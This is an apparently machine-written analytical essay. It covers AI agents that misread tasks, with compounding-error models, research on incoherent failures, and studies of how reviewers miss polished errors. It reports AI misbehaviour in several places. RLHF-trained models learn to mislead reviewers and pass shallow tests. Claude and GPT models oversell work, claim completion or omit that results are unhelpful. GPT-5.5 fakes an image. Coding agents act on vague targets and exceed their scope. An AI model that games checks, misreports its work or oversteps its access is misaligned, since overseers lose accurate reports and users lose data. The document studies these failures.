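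The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that METR's tests had too few very long tasks to give a precise estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

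The simple model fits METR's tasks only loosely, for several reasons:

- Longer tasks aren't always harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly increases between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a much bigger jump. Human time is therefore a poor stand-in for the number of steps.
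- Agents recover from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The simple model doesn't allow for recovery at all.
- The same agent tends to fail the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs an agent six times on each task. If every task were a coin toss, only about 3% would come out the same way all six times.

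There may be no formula that works much better. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

Time horizons are also weak evidence of how often agents misread what people want. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success, and says most jobs are not like this. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update also included some more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. The models may have misjudged what the researchers needed, or lacked the skill to provide it.

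### Adding a misreading at the start

Suppose a model in the dictionary experiment took "running total" to mean the total of the last ten numbers. Its answers would be right for ten turns and then, except by luck, wrong for the rest of the run, even though every lookup and addition was correct. This can happen at any value of $p$, so the mathematical model needs a second quantity.

Let $m$ be the probability that the agent misreads the task at the start and never corrects itself. Assume for now that a misread task is as long and as difficult as the real one. A run can then end in four ways:

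- The agent understands the task and completes it, with probability $(1-m)p^n$. This is the only success.
- It understands the task but makes a slip, with probability $(1-m)(1-p^n)$.
- It misreads the task and also makes a slip, with probability $m(1-p^n)$.
- It misreads the task and completes the wrong one, with probability $m\,p^n$.

The table shows the results for a task of 100 steps when the agent misreads 5% of tasks.

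| Accuracy per step | Succeeds | Understands but slips | Misreads and slips | Completes the wrong task | Misread runs as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 34.8% | 60.2% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 8% |
| 0.999 | 86.0% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 36% |
| 0.9999 | 94.1% | 0.9% | 0.05% | 4.95% | 84% |

As the agent gets better at individual steps, misreading goes from a minor cause of failure to the main one, mostly because the other failures disappear. The agent in the bottom row misreads the same number of tasks as the one in the top row, but it fails 6% of the time instead of 65%, so anyone choosing on success rate alone would pick it.

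The rise in wrong tasks completed is still harmful. The share of misread runs that reach the end grows from just over a third in the top row to 99% in the bottom row. In the damage formula, this is one way skill can raise $s$, the damage from each uncorrected misreading.

The share of runs that complete the wrong task can't exceed $m$. Most of the increase comes as per-step accuracy rises from 0.99 to 0.999, and the next tenfold cut in errors adds less than half a percentage point. On longer tasks, the increase comes at higher accuracies and is much larger. With 1,000 steps, an agent with an accuracy of 0.99 almost never finishes either the right task or the wrong one, while an agent with 0.9999 completes the wrong task in 4.5% of runs.

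People may also give a better agent longer tasks. Suppose they always choose the length at which $p^n$ is one half. Then, at any accuracy, the agent completes the wrong task in 2.5% of runs, and misread runs make up under 10% of failures. But the completed wrong tasks get longer as accuracy rises, from 69 steps at an accuracy of 0.99 to 6,931 at 0.9999. Real use probably falls between this case and the one in the table.

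#### Why a time horizon hardly registers misreadings

The same formula shows how little a 50% horizon depends on $m$. For an agent that misreads a share $m$ of its tasks, the length it completes with probability $s^*$ is

$$n_{s^*} = \frac{\ln\left(s^*/(1-m)\right)}{\ln p}$$

provided $s^*$ is less than $1-m$. With $p$ at 0.999, a misreading rate of 5% shortens the 50% horizon from 693 steps to 642, a loss of 7%. It cuts the 90% horizon roughly in half, from 105 steps to 54. A 99% horizon doesn't exist for such an agent, since it misreads one task in twenty however short the task is. So if METR's tasks did contain misreadings at this rate, its headline figure would hardly change, and someone who needed an agent to be right 99 times in 100 would see a very different picture.

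### When better agents also understand better

The amplification argument is strongest if $m$ stays at 5% while everything else improves. But agents have become much better at noticing gaps in their instructions, as the HiL-Bench scores showed. The next table keeps the 100-step task and lets $m$ fall at different rates as accuracy per step rises from 0.99 to 0.999 to 0.9999.

| Misreading rate at each accuracy | Wrong tasks completed | Misread runs as a share of failures |
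|---|---|---|
| Constant: 5%, 5%, 5% | 1.8%, 4.5%, 4.95% | 8%, 36%, 84% |
| Halves each time: 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% | 1.8%, 2.3%, 1.2% | 8%, 21%, 56% |
| Falls tenfold each time: 5%, 0.5%, 0.05% | 1.8%, 0.45%, 0.05% | 8%, 5%, 5% |

Misreading never becomes an important cause of failure if misreadings fall as fast as slips. If they fall more slowly, misreading can become the main cause even while the agent completes the wrong task less often than before, as in the second row. A growing share of failures from misreading is therefore weak evidence that the problem is getting worse.

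How much an agent's understanding must improve depends on how reliably it already executes each step. When accuracy rises from 0.99 to 0.999, $p^n$ grows about two and a half times, so $m$ has to fall from 5% to about 2% to keep wrong completions level. From 0.999 to 0.9999, $p^n$ grows by only 9%, and $m$ only has to fall from 5% to 4.6%. For tasks an agent already finishes reliably, even modest progress in understanding therefore outweighs further progress in execution. The danger is greatest for tasks agents have only just become able to finish.

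#### When feedback exposes the misreading

An agent may also discover its mistake along the way. Let $q$ be the chance that any given step both contradicts the misreading and makes the agent correct it. The agent then completes the wrong task with probability

$$m\,p^n(1-q)^n$$

With $m$ at 5%, $p$ at 0.999 and 100 steps, a $q$ of 1% lowers the rate of wrong completions from 4.5% to 1.7%, and a $q$ of 5% lowers it to 0.03%. In this version of the model, long tasks are safer in one respect, because they give the agent more chances to notice the misunderstanding.

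Two things make this less reassuring. Evidence counts towards $q$ only if the agent acts on it, and in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues at Villanova studied, agents usually left contradicting evidence unused. Misreadings also differ in how much evidence they produce, so feedback removes those that produce contradictions early and leaves those that produce few or none. Suppose half of the misreadings have a $q of 5% and the other half never produce a contradiction. The average $q$ is 2.5%, which would give wrong completions of about 0.4% if it applied to every misreading, but with this split the figure is 2.3%.

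A more capable agent may also have fewer chances to catch a misreading because it takes fewer steps. METR notes that agents are often several times faster than people partly because they take fewer actions, for instance by writing a program in one go. If the chance $q$ of catching a misreading at each step is 1%, then 82% of misreadings go uncaught in a stronger agent that needs 20 steps, compared with 37% in a weaker one that needs 100.

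### Whether long failures are coherent

The model also assumes that an agent with a wrong idea of its task pursues that idea competently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, research done largely through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They examined whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" that doesn't pursue any goal. Failures became less consistent the longer the models worked.

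Their method is to run the same model on the same question many times, usually 30 or more, and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how far individual results scatter around that average. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

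The calculation is easiest to follow for a coding task, where an automatic test either passes or fails. If a test passes in a share $a$ of the runs, then

$$\underbrace{1-a}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-a)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{variance}}$$

and dividing the variance by the error leaves exactly $a$. A test that passes in 27 of 30 runs has an error of 10% and an incoherence of 90%. One that passes in 3 of 30 has an error of 90% and an incoherence of 10%. On this measure, a model can be highly incoherent because it nearly always succeeds.

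#### The experiments

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that each model attempted 30 times.

In every setting, incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were much less consistent with one another than the shorter ones, but about as accurate.

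The effect of model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions their errors became less consistent, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which means the models learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

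A third piece of evidence is an earlier survey of 15 people. One group ranked 60 AI models, animals, people and institutions by intelligence, and another ranked the same list by coherence. The second group tended to rank entities as less coherent if the first group ranked them as more intelligent. The survey measured people's impressions, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is often impractical for agents, which usually can't undo an action and try again.

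#### The dispute

The paper concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper uses "incoherence" in a different sense from the ordinary one, and that the paper and its announcement blog post switch between the two meanings. For example, a model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent under the paper's definition. RobertM also argued that the experiments couldn't support conclusions about aligning future systems, whatever their results.

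Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism and revised the post, which now uses the phrase "error incoherence". They describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent and call the effect of longer reasoning their most robust finding. They answered the broader objection by arguing that measured trends are a better guide to very capable systems than thought experiments are.

The critics are right about the word. The answer about trends is somewhat persuasive, but the trend with model size is too mixed to extrapolate very far, and the trend with length comes from 2025 models.

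*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results can't settle what the models are like, because they would also fit a hypothesis that has nothing to do with the models. One possible hypothesis is that hard questions have more tempting wrong answers, which would scatter the errors of anyone answering them. Comparing attempts at the same question partly guards against this explanation, because the tempting answers are the same for long and short attempts.

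In METR's figures, GPT-5 mostly failed consistently on tasks near the limit of its ability. It always passed a third of the tasks, always failed a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each task is treated as a single test, variance makes up no more than about 17% of the error, however the mixed results divide. This result covers one model at one task length, so it doesn't contradict the finding that incoherence grows with length, but it does count against the idea that failures on hard tasks are mainly random. It also doesn't show that GPT-5 was pursuing a wrong goal, since an agent that lacks a skill will fail consistently too.

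### When a misreading counts as bias

The benchmarks in *The Hot Mess of AI* and METR's tasks contain few misreadings, because both need a clearly defined right answer. Still, misreadings can also be classified as either bias or variance.

Suppose someone asks an agent 30 separate times to delete the churned users. If the agent always takes "churned" to mean no login for 30 days, the error is all bias. If it uses that definition in half the attempts and looks up the company's own definition in the other half, much of the error is variance.

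An overall rate of 5% could therefore describe two very different agents, here assumed to make no slips:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of misreading | Misreads 5% of requests every time, and the rest never | Misreads every request in 5% of attempts |
| Runs that complete the wrong task | 5% | 5% |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 95% |

Agent B's incoherence score is close to the maximum, yet each run in which it misreads the request is as orderly as one of agent A's. It writes working queries, deletes the accounts it set out to delete and stops. The measure compares the outcomes of separate attempts, so it doesn't show whether the agent stuck to one purpose within an attempt. A customer whose account is deleted in a misread run still loses it, even if the agent would probably have read the request correctly on another try.

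This is the main reason the paper's finding doesn't defeat the argument about misread tasks. The finding would defeat it if longer runs were inconsistent because agents lost track of what they were doing. That would mean a lower $p$ in the formula, and misread runs would break down along with the others. Some runs surely do break down this way, but in the past two years agents have become able to finish much longer tasks, which they couldn't do if their runs usually broke down.

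Hägele and colleagues also describe a case where their conclusion would reverse. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what its developers intended. They worry that if developers specify the objective badly, the second part would come to make up most of the error as greater capability shrinks the rest. The same thing happens in the compounding model, where misread runs make up 84% of failures once slips are rare. Hägele and colleagues are concerned with training rather than a user's request, but in both cases the agent gets better at reaching the wrong goal.

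The distinction does matter for catching misreadings. If someone asks agent B five times how it defines "churned", its answers will sometimes differ, which is a sign that the word needs explaining. Agent A will give the same wrong answer every time, so a majority vote among several copies will confirm it. Agent A would also repeat its mistakes at every company that used it for the same kind of request.

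Stronger models may be moving towards agent A. In the experiment by Baan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated its own answers far more consistently than the smaller models did. If greater capability makes a model settle on the most common reading of a request, the model will misread fewer ordinary requests, but when someone means something unusual, it will misunderstand them in the same way each time.

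## Why good work on the wrong question is hard to detect

If an agent misreads its task and never notices, someone else has to find the mistake. Reviewers usually check that the work reads well, its sources support it, its tests pass and its parts are consistent. An answer to the wrong question can pass all of these checks, because none of them compares the work with what the person wanted.

A colleague who reviews the list of churned users can confirm that the query runs, that it selects everyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days, and that the total matches the number of rows. To find the mistake, the colleague has to know that the company counts users as churned when their contracts lapse, and has to check which rule the query uses. Automated tests won't help if the agent wrote them, since it will have tested for the same 30-day rule.

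### When polish stops being a clue

Most reviewers don't have time to check everything, so they look harder at work that seems rough. This helps them catch a misread task only if the resulting work looks rougher than the rest.

Suppose a weaker agent misreads 10 tasks in 100. Half of its misread work looks rough, compared with a tenth of its other work. A reviewer who inspects only the rough-looking work reads 14 outputs and, with perfect attention, catches five of the ten misreadings. A stronger agent misreads only 4 tasks in 100. But just 1% of its work looks rough, whether or not it understood the task, so the same reviewer catches almost none of its misreadings.

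In these invented figures, $r$ (the share of misreadings corrected in time) falls from 50% to 1%. The misreadings that get through still fall, from 5 per hundred tasks to about 4, but that is a small drop given that the stronger agent misreads 60% fewer tasks. The reviewer can reasonably trust the stronger agent, whose polished work is right 96% of the time, against 94% for the weaker one, but polish no longer helps the reviewer find the exceptions.

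### Well-cited reports on a different question

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tests this directly with deep research agents, which search the web and academic papers and write long reports, usually with citations. Three junior researchers used one of these agents, DR Tulu, for their own work over two weeks. They checked each report carefully and, if it didn't meet their needs, rewrote the question and tried again. In 176 of the 203 resulting pairs of first and final questions, the final one contained information that the first had left out:

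- 45% of the 176 first questions lacked scope, such as a period, place or population.
- 37% lacked a precise technical term.
- 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare.

The team then left the same kinds of information out of questions from three benchmarks. A language model rewrote the questions to remove one kind or all three, and two of the researchers checked the rewrites. Three agents answered both the original and rewritten questions: DR Tulu (8 billion parameters), Tongyi DeepResearch (30 billion), and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded their reports.

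Let $q$ be the complete question, $q_r$ the shortened one, $a(\cdot)$ the agent's report and $S(\cdot\,; q)$ its score for meeting the need expressed in $q$. The effect of the omission is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_q\big[S(a(q_r); q) - S(a(q); q)\big]$$

Both reports are therefore marked against the complete question, which the agent did not see when it answered $q_r$. The table shows the average scores when no information is missing and when all three kinds are removed.

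| Benchmark | Agent | Complete question | Everything removed | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 0.840 | 0.334 | 0.506 | 60% |
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.294 | 0.497 | 63% |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 0.215 | 0.395 | 65% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.524 | 0.377 | 0.147 | 28% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.477 | 0.308 | 0.169 | 35% |
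| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi | 0.438 | 0.207 | 0.231 | 53% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.457 | 0.258 | 0.199 | 44% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 0.431 | 0.259 | 0.172 | 40% |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.391 | 0.214 | 0.177 | 45% |

The citations hardly changed. The researchers measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them, for DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 on the last two benchmarks. With everything removed, it went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. Someone who checked only the citations would have found the misdirected reports about as sound as the others. (That isn't very sound, since about half of DR Tulu's citations failed the check either way.)

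One question asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. When the question didn't mention tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A doctor who had wanted to know about tonsils would see the problem at once, but an assistant asked only to check the references might miss it.

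Removing everything is a harsh test, because no reader could reconstruct the original question from what remained. A single omission lowered scores less, and omitting preferences often made no significant difference. In one case, replacing "sodium hydroxide" and "zeolite" with vaguer words even raised the score, because the agent discussed the right materials anyway.

#### What the agents noticed

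When all three kinds of information were missing, the agents often showed no sign of noticing. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, this happened in more than 70% of runs. GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 13–18% of the runs with all three kinds missing, and the two smaller agents did so in 2% or fewer.

Stating an assumption didn't reliably improve a report's score. For three of the four kinds of rewritten question, scores fell more for reports that stated an assumption than for reports with no sign that the agent had noticed a gap. The researchers suggest that agents may notice mainly the worst gaps, in which case stating the assumption didn't cause the larger drop. The score also doesn't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption. Stating that a report covers bleeding in the lungs doesn't make it more useful to a tonsil surgeon, but it lets the surgeon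 see that the report isn't relevant and stop reading.

#### Whether better agents lost more

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* concludes that higher-scoring agents generally lost more points, but its table clearly supports this only for ResearchQA. On ScholarQA-Bench, higher-scoring agents lost fewer points. On DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu scored highest and lost most, but GPT-5.4 scored lowest and lost slightly more than Tongyi.

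Even on ResearchQA, the better agents started with higher scores, so they could lose more points. Tongyi lost 0.506 points and GPT-5.4 only 0.395, but GPT-5.4 lost a larger share of its original score. The "stronger" agents there are small models trained specifically to write research reports, and GPT-5.4 is more capable in general. Some of GPT-5.4's loss may come from good behaviour, if the judge gave low marks to runs in which it asked a question instead of writing a report. The study is good evidence that an answer to the wrong question can have sound citations, but it provides little evidence about whether greater capability makes this worse.

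### Approval of polished errors

Research on ordinary wrong answers also suggests that progress can make errors harder to see. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Early models often avoided difficult questions. Larger models with more training in following instructions were more likely to give a plausible wrong answer instead, and people who checked the answers often missed these errors.

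*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines one possible cause. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters miss certain errors, the model can earn high ratings by making those errors rather than by making fewer errors.

The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. RLHF barely improved correctness, but it raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points. Reviewers also became much more likely to approve incorrect work. In one question-answering set-up, they approved 65.1% of wrong answers after RLHF, up from 41.0% before.

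The programming test shows how this can happen. In a pilot, the students checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, it wrote programs that were harder to read and partly wrong but passed every test the reviewers thought of.

This result is much stronger evidence about training than about capability, because the models' skill at the tasks hardly changed. The models had 7 billion parameters, the reviewers had little time, and the reward for programs was designed to imitate a shallow check. A developer that rewards models for passing thorough tests should see less of this effect.

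More time and research don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who knew that a model was usually but not always right became more confident in its answers after researching them online, including when the answers were wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes how evaluators reading fluent, well-structured answers filled in gaps and resolved contradictions themselves.

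*Confirmation bias* also reanalyses earlier, more optimistic experiments on supervising AI. It finds that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The advantage may not shrink when a model misreads a request, because the person who asked knows what they wanted, and a model doesn't learn that by studying medicine or databases. The three junior researchers found 176 gaps in their own questions partly because they had this advantage. But nobody counted the gaps they missed, and a reviewer who didn't make the request may lack the advantage.

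### Who reviews agents' code

Software teams often have someone other than the requester review an agent's work. A developer or agent submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague decides whether to accept it.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience reviewing AI-written code, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for it than for human code. When asked what evidence was enough to approve a change, 55.2% chose working through the critical cases themselves for AI code, compared with 28.5% for human code. They also relied less on test coverage for AI code. Working through the critical cases is the right approach for catching misreadings, but a reviewer can do it perfectly and still not know which cases the requester had in mind.

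Data on actual behaviour are less reassuring than the survey. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub collection received no review, and that other AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 2,135 code projects, found that a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for it.

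*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers scrutinized the AI code more closely, or just that it had more problems to fix.

Reviewers also increasingly use AI. In a survey of 2,590 people, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% had used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. An accurate explanation of what the code does helps a reviewer catch a misreading of the task only if the reviewer knows what the code was supposed to do.

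*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The volume of changes outgrew the reviewers' capacity, and the company kept up partly by using AI review and automatic approval. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly. This is evidence that the company wasn't letting through a large amount of defective work, but it is weaker evidence about misunderstood tasks. Developers reverse a change only after somebody realises it was wrong, and a well-built feature that nobody asked for may stay in place for a long time.

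None of these studies compares how well people review work from weaker and stronger models. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labeling the revision as AI-generated made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If people give stronger agents more complicated work, reviewers may miss more errors even if they try just as hard.

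### Experts who know what they want

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tests models on its own staff's tasks and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. The graders know the job well, so they can notice work that answers the wrong question more easily than most reviewers can.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report finding in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back. In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

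This was a false premise about the experiment, and checking the report alone did not reveal it. The runs had failed as reported, the percentage was right, and the conclusion fitted the data. To find the mistake, someone had to check whether the set-up could answer the original question.

By November the leading model had improved, but the same kinds of fault remained. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task drawn from Epoch's work. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks the models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These are mostly failures of judgement, and only some could be misreadings, but they suggest that a spelling check or a test suite often won't find the errors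 strong models still make. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, similarly writes that the newest Claude model's weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes them harder to describe.

#### Overstated work

Work can also look better than it is because the model oversells it. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often did this on hard tasks, playing down problems and stopping early while claiming to have finished. Models seemed to be getting better at making their work look good faster than at the work itself, especially where the results were hard to check.

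These are one expert's observations of two models that Anthropic has since replaced, and Greenblatt notes that the tasks were unusually difficult and the agents unusually autonomous. In a later experiment with similar results, Owen and Bye (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method for training models. Both submitted write-ups that "weren't directly untrue" but left out that their methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

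Overselling and misreading need different checks. Greenblatt found that agents that had stopped early would typically admit it when asked whether they had completed the full instructions. That question would not catch an agent that had misread the instructions, because it would sincerely answer yes. The two problems can also occur together, and a confident report makes a reader less likely to ask.

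Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that this behaviour would greatly diminish within a year, but expected it to persist on tasks where experts often disagree about what counts as good work.

### Stronger models as reviewers

Greater capability could also make mistakes easier to correct. A stronger model can explain its assumptions more clearly, so the user can compare them with the original request. It can also review another model's work more thoroughly than a busy person would, because it has time to read every line. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which collected tasks in which experts had marked errors in reasoning, found that models sometimes outperformed human experts, particularly on medical questions. Models have improved a great deal since then.

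AI reviewers also have weaknesses. Greenblatt of Redwood Research reports that a separate copy of a model, when told to be critical, gave a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work. On harder work, misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer, occasionally even when he had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes GPT-5.5 faking an image of a 3D design. A reviewer could detect the fake only by opening the design file, so an AI judge that couldn't use the software reliably would miss it.

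Misreadings are hard to detect mainly because a second model may make the same mistake as the first. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the mistakes of models from different developers became more alike as capability increased. If two strong models both take "churned" to mean 30 days without a login, the one reviewing the other's list of churned customers will approve it. A reviewer with access to the company's contracts and definitions has a much better chance of catching the error, even if it is a weaker model. The reviewer's knowledge of the intended task may matter more than its capability.

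### Whether correction gets better or worse

Nobody has measured how $r$ changes with capability. Measuring this would take an experiment in which the same reviewers, with the same amount of time, judged work from weaker and stronger agents that had misread some of their tasks. Existing studies vary the training, the complexity of the work or the wording of the question, and most concern wrong answers to clear questions.

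Whether $r$ rises or falls as agents improve probably depends on who reviews the work. If a colleague or another model reviews it without knowing what the requester wanted, $r$ is likely to fall, because better agents make fewer of the clumsy mistakes that used to reveal a misreading. If the requester reads the work and can see how the agent interpreted the request, there is less reason to expect a fall, and clearer explanations from the agent could raise $r$. The overall effect is unknown, but the shift towards automatic approval and review by other agents moves more work into the first case, where correction is likely to get worse.

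## How far the harm from a wrong reading can reach

When nobody catches a misreading in time, the damage depends on how fast the agent works, what its permissions let it reach, how many objects each action affects, whether anyone can undo the result, and whether the agent keeps going when something blocks it. These five factors determine $s$, the average damage from an uncorrected misreading. Both the model and the people who set it up affect all five.

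| | The model's part | The part people play through access and set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How quickly it finds and issues the right commands | Whether risky actions need approval or a delay |
| Permissions | Whether it looks for credentials nobody meant it to use | Which folders, accounts and credentials it can reach |
| Number of objects | Whether it chooses a broad command or a narrow one | Whether it works on one file or on a system that many others depend on |
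| Reversibility | Whether it makes a copy first | Whether backups and undo periods exist outside its reach |
| Persistence | Whether it tries another route when something blocks it | Whether another route exists, and whether someone can stop the run |

For an agent that wrongly deletes things, a rough formula shows how these combine:

$$\text{damage} = c\,(1-b)\,\min(K,\; v\,t)$$

Here $K$ is the number of objects the agent can reach, $v$ is how many it deletes per second, $t$ is the time until someone stops it, $b$ is the share of deleted objects that people can restore, and $c$ is the harm from losing each object for good.

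Suppose an agent wrongly labels 40,000 of the tax software company's customers as churned. A weaker agent deletes their accounts one at a time, two per second, and has deleted 600 when a colleague stops it after five minutes. A stronger agent writes a single bulk command and deletes all 40,000 in under a minute. But if the company can restore 99% of the deleted accounts, it permanently loses 400, fewer than the 600 a company with no backup would lose to the weaker agent.

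Once an agent works faster than people can react, making it even faster adds no damage. The damage then depends on $K$ and $b$, which the company mostly determines. But a persistent agent can change either one by getting around a limit on what it can reach or by deleting the backups along with the accounts.

### Acting on an unclear target

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often agents change the wrong thing when their instructions are unclear. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code project, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task is a simplified version of a real operation that has gone wrong or could. The researchers wrote one explicit instruction per task and derived 31 variants by swapping phrases, for 2,208 prompts in all. The prompts vary in three ways:

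- Intent has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one.
- The target also has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Potential damage has two levels. The instruction places the operation either somewhere contained or on a shared or live system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

The agents ran in isolated containers and didn't need approval for any action. A program compared the environment before and after each run, so it could catch an agent that tidied up the wrong folder and reported success. It counted a *safe success* if the agent had done what the user intended and nothing more. It counted a violation if the agent had changed the wrong object or exceeded the necessary scope, for instance by running a broader command than the task required.

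The next table covers only the runs in which the agent acted, and compares the lowest and highest level of each factor.

| What varied | Safe success | Changed a wrong object | Exceeded the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, clearest to vaguest | 67.9% to 8.6% | 9.6% to 75.1% | 31.4% to 87.0% |
| Intent, clearest to vaguest | 50.9% to 29.4% | 31.9% to 50.4% | 47.3% to 66.3% |
| Potential damage, low to high | 42.4% to 43.0% | 37.3% to 37.6% | 54.9% to 54.3% |

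An unclear target did by far the most harm. The benchmark's design explains part of the drop to 8.6%, since even a sensible guess will usually be wrong if "the old one" could mean any of five branches. More worryingly, the agents often guessed anyway, acting on 59.5% of the prompts with the vaguest targets, compared with 70.9% of those with the clearest.

The agents acted almost as often when the potential damage was high (64.0% of runs) as when it was low (65.5%). These averages give extra weight to DeepSeek-v4, which acted 83% of the time either way. Of the other four combinations of model and scaffold, three acted 3 to 5 percentage points less often when the potential damage was high, and one acted slightly more often. That shows a little caution, but much less than most people would want from someone working on a live database.

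#### The most active model

| Scaffold and model | Safe successes, all runs | Violations, all runs | Violations, runs that acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% |
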